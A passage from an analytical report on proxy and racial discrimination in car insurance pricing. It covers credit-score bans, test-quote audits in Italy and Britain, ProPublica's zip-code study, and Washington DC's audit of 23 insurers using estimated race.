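| Price by score and group | $400 (A), $500 (B) | $600 (A), $700 (B) | $440 | $620 | $180 |
| Price ignoring group | $433 | $675 | $482 | $578 | $97 |
| Discrimination-free price | $450 | $650 | $490 | $570 | $80 |

An insurer that ignores group charges about $242 more for a low score. But within either group a low score adds only $200 to expected claims, so the other $42 is the proxy effect, which the correction removes. The coefficient would also shift by $42, or 17% of its original value, between Huang and Hooker's two regressions.

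The gap between the groups' average prices falls only from about $97 to $80. Low scores add $200 to the price and are 40 percentage points more common in group B, which leaves a gap of $80 (40% of $200). Removing a proxy effect therefore doesn't remove a demographic disparity, and isn't meant to. The same four researchers describe a model in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) that is free of proxy discrimination but fails the three most common tests of fairness between groups. Anyone who thinks that low scores result from past discrimination will find the remaining $80 unfair, and the formula doesn't correct for that.

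Insurers have the opposite objection, that the corrected prices are less accurate. Drivers with low scores cost $675 on average but pay $650, while those with high scores cost $433 and pay $450. If only one insurer made the correction, competitors could undercut it for high-score drivers, and it would attract low-score drivers at a loss of $25 each. The method is therefore more realistic as a rule for the whole market than as a voluntary policy.

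Total revenue stays the same in this example, at an average of $530 per driver, because group B costs $100 more at both scores. In other cases, the corrected prices may bring in too much or too little. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that an insurer can choose different group weights to fix this. The causal argument for the formula also holds only if claims arise in a particular way.

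There is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes Lindholm and colleagues' analysis of a motor insurance portfolio. Young members of one ethnic minority would have paid more under standard models than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

### The need for data on race

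An insurer can't calculate μ(x, d) without knowing which group each customer in its claims data belongs to. It doesn't need to ask new customers for their group, because the final price is the same for everyone with the same permitted characteristics. But an insurer that avoids collecting race in order to avoid discrimination can't directly measure or correct a proxy effect.

To work around missing data on protected traits, researchers have used multi-task networks, which can learn when those traits are known for only some customers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to data altered to protect privacy. Regulators more often estimate race, for instance with BIFSG, which uses a person's name and address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) links growing interest in tests that use estimated race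 to settings where data on protected groups are unavailable or the law restricts their use. Colorado and New York have written their own tests for insurers.

### Banning the variable instead

A regulator can avoid these calculations by banning the variable. A ban requires no data on race, and anyone with the rating plan and tier rules can check compliance. According to the FTC, by 2006 Hawaii had banned the use of credit information in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts had effectively banned it through rate regulation.

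Washington State's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, issued an emergency rule banning credit scores in March 2021. A judge refused to suspend it the following month, as the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2021) announced, but insurers won a narrow ruling against it in October. Kreidler adopted another rule in February 2022. As Orrick's *WA Superior Court* (2022) explains, this one banned credit scores for three years in car, homeowners' and renters' insurance, to prevent discriminatory pricing when the CARES Act, the federal pandemic relief law, ended.

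Judge Indu Thomas overturned the rule in July 2022, before it had taken effect. According to Insurance Journal (2022), she said the record contained credible information that the use of credit scores was discriminatory. But a state statute specifically allowed insurers to use the scores, so Kreidler had exceeded his authority, and better statistics would not have saved the rule. He did not appeal. Montemayor had warned Texas legislators in 2005 that a ban without a new statute could spend years in court.

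New York was more successful with education and occupation. After investigating for several years, its Department of Financial Services found that some insurers used these characteristics to place new customers in price tiers without clearly showing that they were related to driving ability (Insurance Journal, *GEICO to Comply with New York Reg Banning Discriminatory Auto Insurance Rates*, 2018). Since March 2018, a rule has prohibited the practice unless the insurer can justify it to the regulator's satisfaction. GEICO, Liberty Mutual, Allstate and Progressive, which together insured most of the market, soon agreed to comply.

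The rule puts the burden of proof on the insurer, so the regulator does not have to show that occupation is a proxy for race, or even that it fails to predict claims. According to Consumer Reports' *Improving Fairness in Auto Insurance Pricing*, the two factors had affected 60% of customers, yet no company offered a justification when the department asked for one. Insurers may have had no good evidence, or they may have decided that the factors weren't worth defending in public. Consumer Reports, which campaigns against such factors, put compliance at 99% of the market.

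In 2019, California's insurance department collected data on discounts for members of professional and other groups. It found that drivers in ZIP codes with lower incomes, less education and more residents of color were less likely to get these discounts. This showed a disparity between neighborhoods, but a proxy test would also have had to compare the claims of drivers of the same race who did and didn't get the discount.

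A ban removes accurate information about risk that the correction keeps. If the insurer in the example could not use scores at all, every driver would pay $530. That would eliminate the $80 gap between the groups, but also the $200 difference that scores correctly predict within each group. Montemayor had warned that an overnight ban would raise premiums for many customers whose risk had not changed.

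A ban on one variable can also give others more influence. The FTC found that using credit scores lowered predicted claims for Asian customers by 4.9%, even though their scores were close to average. When it tried to explain this, it noticed that without scores its model put more weight on being a recent customer and on buying little liability cover, both of which were common among Asian customers. Banning scores would tend to restore that weight, and the ban would not require anyone to check whether the variables that replaced scores were proxies too.

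## Audits from outside with test quotes and public data

Anyone can ask an insurer for a quote, so researchers, reporters and charities have used quotes to look for discrimination without access to claims records or pricing models. They have found problems that regulators missed, but have also drawn some conclusions that quotes alone can't support.

### Changing a driver's birthplace

Italian car insurers used nationality freely in their prices until 2010, when a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued his insurer over a 30% surcharge. In 2012 Italy's anti-discrimination office recommended that insurers charge Italians and foreigners the same, all else being equal. In 2014 the insurance regulator, IVASS, asked companies to stop using country of birth to set prices. Both were recommendations, whereas European law forbids insurers to set individual premiums by gender. Quote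 forms still asked for birthplace and gender, so outsiders could test whether the answers affected the price.

For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris, Mishler and colleagues collected test quotes in July 2020 by entering invented drivers on a popular comparison website. The 2,160 profiles covered every permitted combination of gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, mileage and claims history, and produced 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

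Two quotes can differ for reasons unrelated to the driver, such as an insurer having just updated its rates. To limit this, the researchers requested quotes for all 12 combinations of gender and birthplace for an otherwise identical driver, one after another in random order. They then repeated the first request unchanged as a control, to measure how much quotes varied when the driver's details stayed the same. Because of a design flaw, they ran this control for only 71 of the 180 sets of requests. The table compares the average of the five cheapest quotes.

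| Change to the driver | Median change in price | Pairs that matched to within €5 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Ghana instead of Milan | +€84 | 5% |
| Born in Laos instead of Milan | +€78 | 6% |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | +€53 | 6% |
| Born in Romania instead of Milan | +€39 | 9% |
| Born in Rome instead of Milan | +€7 | 5% |
| Female instead of male | €0 | 39% |
| None (control pair) | €0 | 89% |

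In the gender row, the median difference was zero, but far fewer pairs matched than in the controls, so gender affected what drivers saw, sometimes in women's favor and sometimes in men's. Comparing average prices instead of individual pairs would have missed this. The most extreme gaps against women mostly arose because the company with the man's cheapest quote didn't appear in the woman's results.

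To check that the comparison site wasn't responsible for the birthplace surcharges, Fabris and colleagues requested 288 quotes directly from one insurer that December. The insurer's median surcharge for drivers born in Ghana or Laos was €213, and the largest surcharges exceeded €1,000.

Claims data probably could not justify the Laos surcharge, since only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy. One insurer had told the anti-discrimination office that it used birthplace as a proxy for the country where a driver got a license. But its website asked when the driver had moved to Italy, and the invented drivers had arrived two years before getting their licenses, which suggests they got them there. Four of the nine companies apparently used neither birthplace nor gender, so insurers could evidently set prices without them.

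The audit also confirmed IVASS's suspicion that riskier drivers were getting fewer quotes. The regulator had tried seven driver profiles on six comparison sites in 2014 and seemed to find this pattern, which some of the sites blamed on timeouts. In the larger sample, 18-year-olds saw 7.1 quotes on average and 32-year-olds saw 9.8, while repeated identical requests differed by only 0.17. Italian insurers are legally required to offer compulsory cover to all drivers, but one company appeared for every driver living in Rome or Milan and only 26% of those in Naples.

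### The insurers' answers and the repeat audit

Fabris and colleagues did not name the companies. A journalist who repeated the test for AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* named four, and two replied. Genertel denied using place of birth and said that unreal data creates an unreal profile, which can change the price. This is a weak objection to a paired test, because the drivers born in Milan and Ghana were both fictional. Mps said it had found lower risks among people who live away from their birthplace, such as a Neapolitan in Rome, but by that reasoning drivers born abroad should get a discount.

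In 2022 IVASS surveyed 93 insurers about their use of machine learning. Of those using it, 56% said they had internal checks for unfair treatment of customers (Vergati, Rositano and Laurenza, 2023, *Indagine sull'utilizzo degli algoritmi di Machine Learning da parte delle imprese assicurative*). The report does not mention birthplace. An insurer could truthfully say that it checks its machine learning models for unfair treatment and still use birthplace as a factor in an ordinary generalized linear model.

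Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries, again using the five cheapest quotes. Drivers born in Morocco faced a median surcharge of €252 over those born in Milan, and drivers born in China €128. The surcharge for Naples was €113, but it had not necessarily doubled since 2020, because the mix of invented drivers had changed. Outside audits like this one depend on what the website allows. The comparison site blocked automated collection, so the researchers had to enter some of the queries by hand and drop several of the original test values.

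### Why a paired test misses proxies

Fabris and colleagues tested a standard called fairness through unawareness, which requires that:

price(s, x) = price(s′, x)

Here s and s′ are any two values of the protected trait, and x is everything else on the form. If the two prices differ by more than the prices within the control pairs do, the trait must have affected the price, because nothing else about the driver changed.

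But a proxy is part of x, which the test holds fixed. In the earlier renting example, an auditor who switches the driver from group A to group B and leaves "renter" alone gets the same price twice. An insurer that never asks about the group passes automatically. If the auditor changes "renter" to "homeowner", the price falls, but this shows only that the insurer uses homeownership. To find out whether homeownership is a proxy, the auditor would need claims data for renters and owners within the same group.

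Test quotes also cannot show how insurers price renewals, because an invented driver is always a new customer. They could not have revealed price walking or Allstate's use of retention models.

### Premiums and claims by zip code

An outsider needs some measure of claims to judge whether a price difference reflects risk. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and Consumer Reports asked the insurance regulators of all 50 states and Washington, DC, for claims data by zip code. Only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied it.

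The reporters also obtained quotes from a commercial data company, and in 2017 they published an analysis of more than 100,000 liability premiums. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* sets out the method. Every quote was for the same customer, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record and excellent credit who drove a Toyota Camry. For each zip code, the reporters calculated the risk as:

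average loss = liability claims paid by insurers ÷ number of insured cars

For each insurer, they then fitted two curves relating premiums to average loss, one for minority zip codes and one for the rest, and compared the average premiums the curves predicted for risky areas. A ratio of 1.10 meant the teacher would pay 10% more in minority zip codes than in others with similar losses. The ratio exceeded 1.10 for 33 of 34 insurers in Illinois, 21 of 25 in Missouri, about half of the 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California.

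ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* gives an example from Chicago. Insurers had paid out about $172 a year per car in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority area, and $216 in Lake View, a largely white one. Yet Geico Casualty quoted the same teacher $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

The Illinois total is weaker evidence of unfair pricing than it seems. Since 1972, state law has required each insurer to charge the same base price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago, which contains a third of the state's minority neighborhoods. Allstate Indemnity's ratio was 1.42 across Illinois but 1.015 within Chicago, and State Farm Mutual's fell from 1.19 to 0.995. For these insurers, most of the gap was between Chicago and the rest of the state. People in Chicago's minority neighborhoods may still have paid too much for their risk,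 as may their white neighbors. Within the city, however, eight companies, including several Geico companies, charged at least 10% more in risky minority areas.

### The rebuttals and California's investigation

California's insurance department said ProPublica's "flawed methodology results in a flawed conclusion", because one insurer's losses in a zip code may differ greatly from the industry average. The industry's Insurance Information Institute objected that the reporters had compared the losses of all drivers in a zip code with the premium of a single driver (*I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, Insurance Journal, 2017).

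The institute's objection is serious. Suppose insurers pay out an average of $200 per car in two zip codes. In the first, 80% of drivers are careful and cost $175 each, while the other 20% cost $300 each. In the second, half are careful and cost $100 each, and half cost $300 each. A careful driver costs 75% more to insure in the first zip code, perhaps because the roads are worse, but the averages are identical. If the first zip code has mostly minority residents, an insurer that prices the teacher exactly by cost will look biased. With different numbers, the same averages could hide real bias.

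ProPublica replied that insurers' own losses were unlikely to differ from the average in a way that consistently justified higher prices in minority neighborhoods. But the ratios for all insurers in a state relied on the same loss data, so a systematic flaw in that data could shift them all in the same direction.

In their second and better reply, the reporters reran the analysis for Allied, a Nationwide subsidiary, using California losses that Nationwide had disclosed in a 2015 filing. The disparity rose from 14% to 21%. This answers the department's objection for one insurer, but not the institute's, because Nationwide's figures were also averages over its customers. The correlation between Nationwide's losses and the state's was only 0.43, which supports the department's point that the industry average is a rough guide.

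California's commissioner opened an investigation that spring, after community groups asked for one. Public Advocates' *Commissioner Jones Follow Up Letter 5-24-17* (2017) complained that the department was conducting the investigation in private. The department eventually required Nationwide and USAA to adjust their rates, according to ProPublica's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates*.

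The companies had grouped zip codes incorrectly. A California insurer with too few claims in a zip code to estimate its risk must combine its own data with the state's. If there are still too few claims, it may pool neighboring zip codes. The reporters had read the filings of the insurers with the highest ratios and noticed that these insurers used this provision, often giving a lower risk than the state's data suggested to sparsely populated areas, which tended to be whiter. The department's review confirmed that insurers had misapplied the rule, and Ken Allen, a deputy commissioner, said the companies had made "some subjective determinations".

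California approves rates before insurers can use them, so the department could already examine these groupings. The reporters' statistics showed which filings deserved closer review, though they didn't prove discrimination.

### The "ethnicity penalty" in Britain

In March 2022 Citizens Advice, the charity whose complaint had helped bring about Britain's ban on price walking, reported what it called an ethnicity penalty in car insurance. The first of its two kinds of evidence came from 18,000 people who had sought help with debt in 2021 and listed their spending. People of color reported paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people, and Hann, Lynn and colleagues note in *Discriminatory Pricing* that the pattern held after controls for gender, age and income. But people in debt are not typical customers, and the charity had no claims data.

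The second was a set of 649 test quotes, described in The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. Citizens Advice used six invented customers and eight postcodes in England and kept most details the same, including the car and the absence of claims. The postcode made a statistically significant difference to the quotes, but the customer's name did not. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where more than half of residents belonged to ethnic minorities.

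The Association of British Insurers answered that its members "never use ethnicity as a factor when setting prices", Insurance Times reported. The test with names is consistent with that, but neither it nor the test with postcodes can show whether postcodes act as a proxy for ethnicity. The charity tried to allow for local crime, deprivation and road accidents, but eight postcodes are too few to separate these from ethnicity, however many quotes it collected in each. The BBC later repeated the exercise with 6,000 addresses and found quotes about a third higher in some of the most diverse areas, according to Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*. The BBC covered enough areas but still left out insurers' claims costs.

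Citizens Advice's *Discriminatory pricing* described its research as exploratory and called on the FCA to investigate. The FCA had asked major insurers to explain how they avoided unlawful discrimination. The insurers said they did not collect or use data on race, and the FCA saw nothing in their answers to suggest they were breaking the law. The FCA then decided to examine their prices.

### What compelled data added

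The FCA already had suitable records, because it had collected them from insurers to evaluate the ban on price walking. In December 2025 it published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, in which Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies. Each record included the premium, the customer's age and postcode, and the insurer's estimate of expected claims. The records did not include ethnicity, so the economists used census figures for each customer's local area, typically home to 1,000 to 3,000 people.

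They used a regression to control for expected claims, age, type of policy, insurer and whether the area was urban or rural, and most of the price gap disappeared. The last column below shows what remained, relative to a hypothetical area where everyone was white.

| | Residents from ethnic minorities | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bristol | 22% | £515 | £14 |
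| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Without the controls, the difference in Luton was almost £300. Citizens Advice had therefore found a real gap and measured its size roughly correctly, but most of the gap was associated with insurers' expected costs, which the charity could not observe. Barakov and colleagues suggest that overheads, extra charges for uncertainty or risks missing from the claims estimates could explain the rest.

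The analysis is strong evidence that insurers weren't adding large markups to their cost estimates in diverse areas, but much weaker evidence about the estimates themselves. If an insurer's claims model uses a proxy for ethnicity, the proxy raises both expected claims and the premium, and the regression counts the increase as risk. Controlling for the insurer has a similar drawback. If cheaper companies avoid quoting in diverse areas, as one did in Naples, residents pay more, but the regression attributes this to their choice of insurer.

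The economists compared expected with actual claims and found no sign that insurers overestimated costs by a larger percentage in diverse areas. But actual claims were missing or zero for 53% of policies, and the economists couldn't always tell whether the data was missing or the driver had made no claim. Even with perfect records, the comparison would not detect a proxy like the renter factor, which matched renters' average claims exactly. To test for such a proxy, the FCA would have needed the insurers' full set of risk factors, which it did not have, and each customer's ethnicity, which the insurers said they did not collect.

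## Washington, DC's audit of 23 car insurers

A year before the FCA published its study, the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) in Washington, DC, tried to get around the lack of data on race by estimating each customer's race. DISB had already inspected some insurers' pricing models after holding public hearings in 2018 and 2019. It concluded that the models worked as intended and contained no factors that would directly introduce bias, but it couldn't tell whether the models were biased unintentionally.

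In 2020 a committee at DC's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) drafted a plan to address insurers' use of credit scores, education, occupation, homeownership and marital status. After reading comments on the draft, DISB decided that it needed data first. It found that nobody had the right data, so it decided to collect its own and hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, to analyze it. DISB published the results in November 2024 in *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*.

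### What the insurers handed over

The data call covered every company that sold personal car insurance in the District between 2019 and 2021. DISB (2024) counted 23 and called the examination the first of its kind. Insurers had to supply their quotes, premiums and losses, but in its *Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, DISB promised not to require detailed information about their models. It also promised that the results would not decide any rate filing and that it would not publish any company's data, so the public never learned which insurers had the largest racial gaps. DISB committed to proposing legislation if it found that certain factors had led to unintentional bias.

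ORCAA analyzed only policies with one car and one driver, which let it match each premium to one person. These made up 64% of policies and 54% of premiums. In a preliminary check of larger policies, average premiums were about 50% higher but the pattern by race was similar. Neither DISB nor ORCAA audited the insurers' data for accuracy.

DISB's actuaries had approved all the rates in the study as not unfairly discriminatory. The audit examined whether many approved factors together could still harm one racial group across the whole market.

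### Estimating race from names and addresses

ORCAA estimated race with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). The method starts with the racial makeup of people who have a given surname, then adjusts it for the first name and address:

P(race | names and address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(address | race)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The last step is to scale the results so that the probabilities for all races add up to 100%.

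Suppose, ignoring other groups, that 40% of people with a customer's surname are Black and 60% are white. The customer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people. The customer's census block is home to six of every million Black Americans and one of every million white Americans. Multiplying these figures gives 0.4 × 2 × 6 = 4.8 for Black and 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6 for white. The probability that the customer is Black is 4.8 ÷ (4.8 + 0.6), or about 89%.

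ORCAA calculated probabilities for seven categories and gave each customer the most likely label. It would count the customer in the example as Black and disregard the 11% chance that the label was wrong. ORCAA located 303,260 of 322,329 addresses (94%) and skipped any name or address it could not match.

DISB did not estimate how many of its labels were wrong, but researchers have checked similar methods against voters' self-reported race. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) labeled every Florida voter with their most likely race, based on surname and address. This overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the probabilities instead reduced the errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points. ORCAA also used first names, which help, especially when a surname is rare. But *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race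 Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) found that predictions were still worse for most groups when the surname was missing from the census list. About 12% of the voters it studied in Florida and North Carolina had unlisted surnames, and Hispanic people were overrepresented in that group.

Mislabeling drivers' race can make a gap in what they pay look too small. Suppose Black drivers pay $1,100 on average and white drivers pay $700. If 15% of the people labeled Black are white and 10% of those labeled white are Black, the labeled groups pay $1,040 and $740 on average, and the gap shrinks from $400 to $300. Chasalow and colleagues prove that wrong labels always shrink the gap within one area, provided that people of the same race pay the same on average whatever their names.

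Across a whole city, the method can instead overstate the racial gap in premiums. In a hypothetical city with two neighborhoods of equal size, the first is 80% Black and 20% white, and everyone there pays $1,000. The second is 20% Black and 80% white, and everyone there pays $700. Black residents pay $940 on average and white residents pay $760, a gap of $180. If the method labeled everyone by the majority race of their neighborhood, it would report a gap of $300. The District bans pricing by territory, but average premiums can still differ between neighborhoods because residents differ in characteristics that insurers use, such as credit scores.

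*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that giving each person a single race label tended to overstate a racial disparity in mortgage data, while weighting people by their probabilities of belonging to each race tended to understate it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* tested car insurance premiums by ZIP code in North Carolina and found that inferred race could make a disparity look smaller or larger than self-reported race did. DISB's dollar figures are therefore less exact than they look, and could be too high or too low. ORCAA could have shown how much using labels mattered by repeating its analysis with the probabilities it had already calculated.

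### A definition with three blanks

DISB defined fairness with a sentence that a regulator has to complete. In slightly different words, premiums are racially equitable if:

[the difference] in average premium between races is [small enough] once the analysis has controlled for [allowed factors]

DISB filled the first blank with a linear regression, which it considered easy to understand:

premium = constant + β₁ × Asian or Pacific Islander + β₂ × Black + β₃ × Hispanic + allowed factors

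Each racial variable is 1 for people with that label and 0 for everyone else. White drivers are the reference group, so β₂ is how much more Black drivers pay, in dollars, after the controls. ORCAA also ran the regression on the logarithm of the premium and got substantially the same results.

DISB did not set a limit on the acceptable gap because it wanted to measure a baseline first. It suggested that a later rule might require action from insurers whose gap was above the District's median, or set an absolute limit that tightened each year. The median rule would always flag about half the insurers, however small their gaps became.

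The third blank involves the most judgment. DISB named three ways for a factor to qualify:

- It has a "rational explanation", meaning a plausible account of how it relates to losses that an ordinary consumer could follow. Driving record is an example.
- It is unlikely to be strongly correlated with race. Gender is an example.
- It passes a "balancing test", which DISB had not yet designed, because its value in predicting claims outweighs its role as a proxy for race.

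These rules can exclude a factor that predicts claims accurately. An insurance trade group said it had studies linking credit scores to hard braking and acceleration. DISB replied that it would allow hard braking itself as a factor, but that an insurer using a stand-in for it should have to consider a balancing test.

DISB applied its rules unevenly. It had named marital status among the possible proxies for race that prompted the project, but ORCAA still controlled for it. If marital status is a proxy, controlling for it hides part of the gap DISB wanted to measure.

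### How much the controls explained

White drivers paid an average of $705 a year, Asian and Pacific Islander drivers $722, Hispanic drivers $849 and Black drivers $1,031, which was $326 more than white drivers paid.

Controlling for four factors, including driving record and the ages of the driver and car, reduced the gap to $295. Adding the remaining controls, which included coverage limits, marital status and whether the driver had previously let coverage lapse, reduced it to $271. Together, the controls explained only about 17% of the original gap.

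ORCAA handled past claims separately because the data covered only three years and drivers could not be tracked from one insurer to another. Each claim was associated with a premium about $30 higher in the next policy period. More than 80% of drivers in every group had no claims, so DISB reasoned that claims could not explain much of the remaining $271. This reasoning is weak because the $30 comes from a regression that already controlled for the previous premium, which would include any surcharge for earlier claims.

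The same regression produced what DISB called a "Black penalty" of $35, the extra amount Black drivers paid after controlling for their previous premium and claims. This is not necessarily a new charge at each renewal, because premiums in the regression drift about 9% of the way back toward the average each period. If one group's average is $326 higher, its members will tend to pay about $31 more than people in the other group who previously had the same premium, even if the gap between the groups never grows.

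DISB acknowledged that a rating plan fully determines each premium and that the plans don't include race. The remaining $271 must therefore come from other characteristics that differ by race, or from details the controls captured poorly. DISB suspected credit scores and discounts for homeownership, education, buying several policies and paying in full. But it had not collected data on credit scores or homeownership, two of the characteristics that prompted the project, so it could not test how much of the gap they explained.

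DISB also asked insurers about their own practices. None reported checking whether a factor was correlated with race, or doing anything to reduce possible bias, before using it.

### Losses and the two readings of them

Black drivers' average losses (what insurers paid on their claims) were 2.38 times white drivers'. ORCAA could compare losses with premiums for only 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020, so the premiums below differ slightly from the headline figures. The last column is premiums minus losses, which is what insurers had left for expenses and profit.

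| Inferred race | Average premium | Average losses | Losses per premium dollar | Left after losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 | $453 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 | $455 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 | $489 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 | $413 |

Losses per premium dollar were about 1.65 times as high for Black drivers as for white drivers. This ratio overstates the difference in insurers' earnings because some expenses are similar for every policy. Black drivers cost insurers $355 more in claims than white drivers and paid $314 more in premiums, leaving insurers about $41 less per driver after claims.

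Hispanic drivers, by contrast, paid $149 more than white drivers but cost insurers only $114 more in claims. The $35 gap doesn't prove an overcharge, since commissions and taxes rise with the premium, but comparing losses per premium dollar hides it.

Insurers saw the results as a vindication. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, quoted in Carrier Management, pointed out that every group with higher premiums also had more claims and higher losses. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, another trade group, said the study did not support the idea that protected groups faced unfair discrimination. The Consumer Federation of America drew the opposite conclusion in *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024), calling insurers' pricing algorithms "broken" and urging the District to end the racial gap in premiums.

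The insurers were applying the cost standard, and the loss figures support them on that point. The consumer group objected to the characteristics that produced the higher prices. According to its figures, District drivers with clean records paid an average of $557 in 2020 if they had excellent credit and $1,306 if they had poor credit. A Black driver with a clean record and poor credit pays more because of that credit score, regardless of what other Black drivers' claims cost.

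High losses for a group also don't rule out proxy discrimination. In the earlier renting example, group B drivers cost $500 but paid $468, yet the renter factor was a pure proxy. DISB could not repeat the FTC's test of credit scores because it lacked the scores, though it had the claims and an estimate of race.

DISB wrote that there was no evidence that Black and Hispanic drivers drove less safely. Their higher losses may be consistent with this, because claims also depend on where people drive and park. DISB suggested that roads may be worse in poorer neighborhoods, and that wealthy drivers more often have off-street parking and can pay for small repairs without making a claim. It had not tested these explanations, and the claims would be costs to an insurer whatever their cause. DISB therefore proposed considering subsidies or tax credits as well as changes to insurance rules.

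### Quotes and sales agents

An insurer could also treat people differently before they buy, for example by quoting some of them prices that drive them away. To check for this, ORCAA examined "serious" quotes, for which the insurer had validated the customer's name and address, obtained some outside data such as driving records, and shown a price. About 13% of these quotes led to a purchase.

Racial differences in quotes were similar to those in premiums, whether or not people accepted the quotes. DISB concluded that quoting was probably not a separate source of bias. However, the data were noisy because insurers give quotes at different stages and through different channels.

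Quotes from agents were lower than those from other sales channels and had a smaller racial gap, but Black consumers were less likely to use an agent. Some people in the industry thought that agents helped customers find discounts. Customers who use agents may also be cheaper to insure, and ORCAA's comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### The actuaries' objections

DISB had published a draft for comment in May 2024. The American Academy of Actuaries' committee on fairness complained in *Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024) that DISB had not defined "harm" or "bias", and argued that a higher average premium for one group was not in itself harm under insurance law or actuarial practice.

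The committee's technical criticisms apply directly to the $271 figure. ORCAA sorted driving records into three categories, so it treated a driver with one minor accident the same as a driver with four, although insurers usually add a surcharge for each incident. Its model had no interactions between factors, so it couldn't capture the extra risk of being young, male and unmarried at once. It also did not control for mileage, type of car, deductible, or whether a customer had full or liability-only coverage.

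Better controls would not necessarily shrink the gap. If white drivers more often buy full coverage, comparing identical coverage would widen it. In its *Comments on Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024), the Consumer Federation of America asked DISB to investigate credit information, education, occupation, homeownership, previous insurer and lapses in coverage as possible causes of the gap.

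The final version explained how ORCAA had treated names it couldn't match, which the actuaries had asked about. The headline gap was still $326.

### The proposed balancing test

DISB has not announced any penalty or rate change as a result of the audit. This is unsurprising, because it had set no threshold and had promised not to let the results decide a rate filing. In January 2026 it proposed a way to choose which factors insurers may use. According to Legal Aid DC (2026), the proposal has three "sieves". The first lets through factors with a rational explanation, the second keeps certain historical factors, and the third is the balancing test.

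According to NAMIC's *Draft Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2026), the test scores a factor by dividing the information it adds about risk by the amount of the racial gap it would explain, and a higher score is better. Suppose adding mileage to a model improves its predictions by 6% and explains $10 of the gap, while adding education improves them by 3% and explains $60. Mileage would score 0.6 and education 0.05.

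In the 2024 regression, explaining part of the gap with allowed factors made the remaining gap look more acceptable. The balancing test instead gives a lower score to a factor that explains a large part of the gap, because that factor may be the reason one group pays more.

NAMIC asked DISB to withdraw or substantially revise the test. It objected that DISB had not defined the formulas, the threshold or the method of inferring race, and that the result could depend on the order in which DISB tested the factors. Suppose credit score and homeownership overlap, so that either alone explains $80 of the gap and the two together explain $100. DISB would then attribute $80 to whichever factor it tested first and only $20 to the other.

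The American Academy of Actuaries' *Automobile Insurance Balancing Test* (2026) found the ratio hard to interpret because its two parts measure different things, and recommended weighing the two qualitatively. The ratio can also favor a nearly useless factor, since one that improves predictions by 0.1% and explains 10 cents of the gap would score 1, better than mileage. But if DISB judged factors purely qualitatively, insurers would have less warning of which ones it might reject.

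The actuaries and Legal Aid DC agreed that DISB should not exempt familiar factors from scrutiny. Legal Aid DC argued that decades of data from redlining, the practice of denying services to minority neighborhoods, could not justify continued pricing by location. DISB was still receiving comments in the summer of 2026 and appears not to have adopted the test since.

### A second data call

In February 2026 DISB also proposed collecting more data to find out why losses differed by race. Its *Unintentional Bias Claims Analysis* would require the District's ten largest car insurers to supply claims and policy information for 2022 to 2024. DISB would compare claims by type, size, time of day and how insurers handled them, and check them against city records of street lighting, potholes and speed cameras. The proposal describes the earlier loss ratio of 2.38 as controlling for driver and vehicle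 characteristics, but in the 2024 report it is a simple ratio of averages.

The American Academy of Actuaries warned in *Data Call* (2026) that DISB's draft data call seemed to request only policies with claims. If two groups each have 100 claims, but one has 1,000 policies and the other 500, the second group claims twice as often, and DISB could not see this from the data.

NAMIC's *Draft Private Passenger Auto Claims and Policy Data Call* (2026) pointed out that the draft again omitted premiums and rating factors such as credit scores, which DISB would need for a credible balancing test. NAMIC also asked DISB to replace customers' names and addresses with coded identifiers and approximate locations to protect privacy. But without names, DISB could not use BIFSG to compare claims by race unless someone else estimated race before DISB received the data.

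## Colorado and New York write tests for proxy discrimination

Washington, DC, measured a racial gap in premiums before deciding how large a gap it would accept. Colorado's legislature had instead started with a ban on discriminatory data and models in 2021, and left the insurance commissioner to work out how insurers should test for them.

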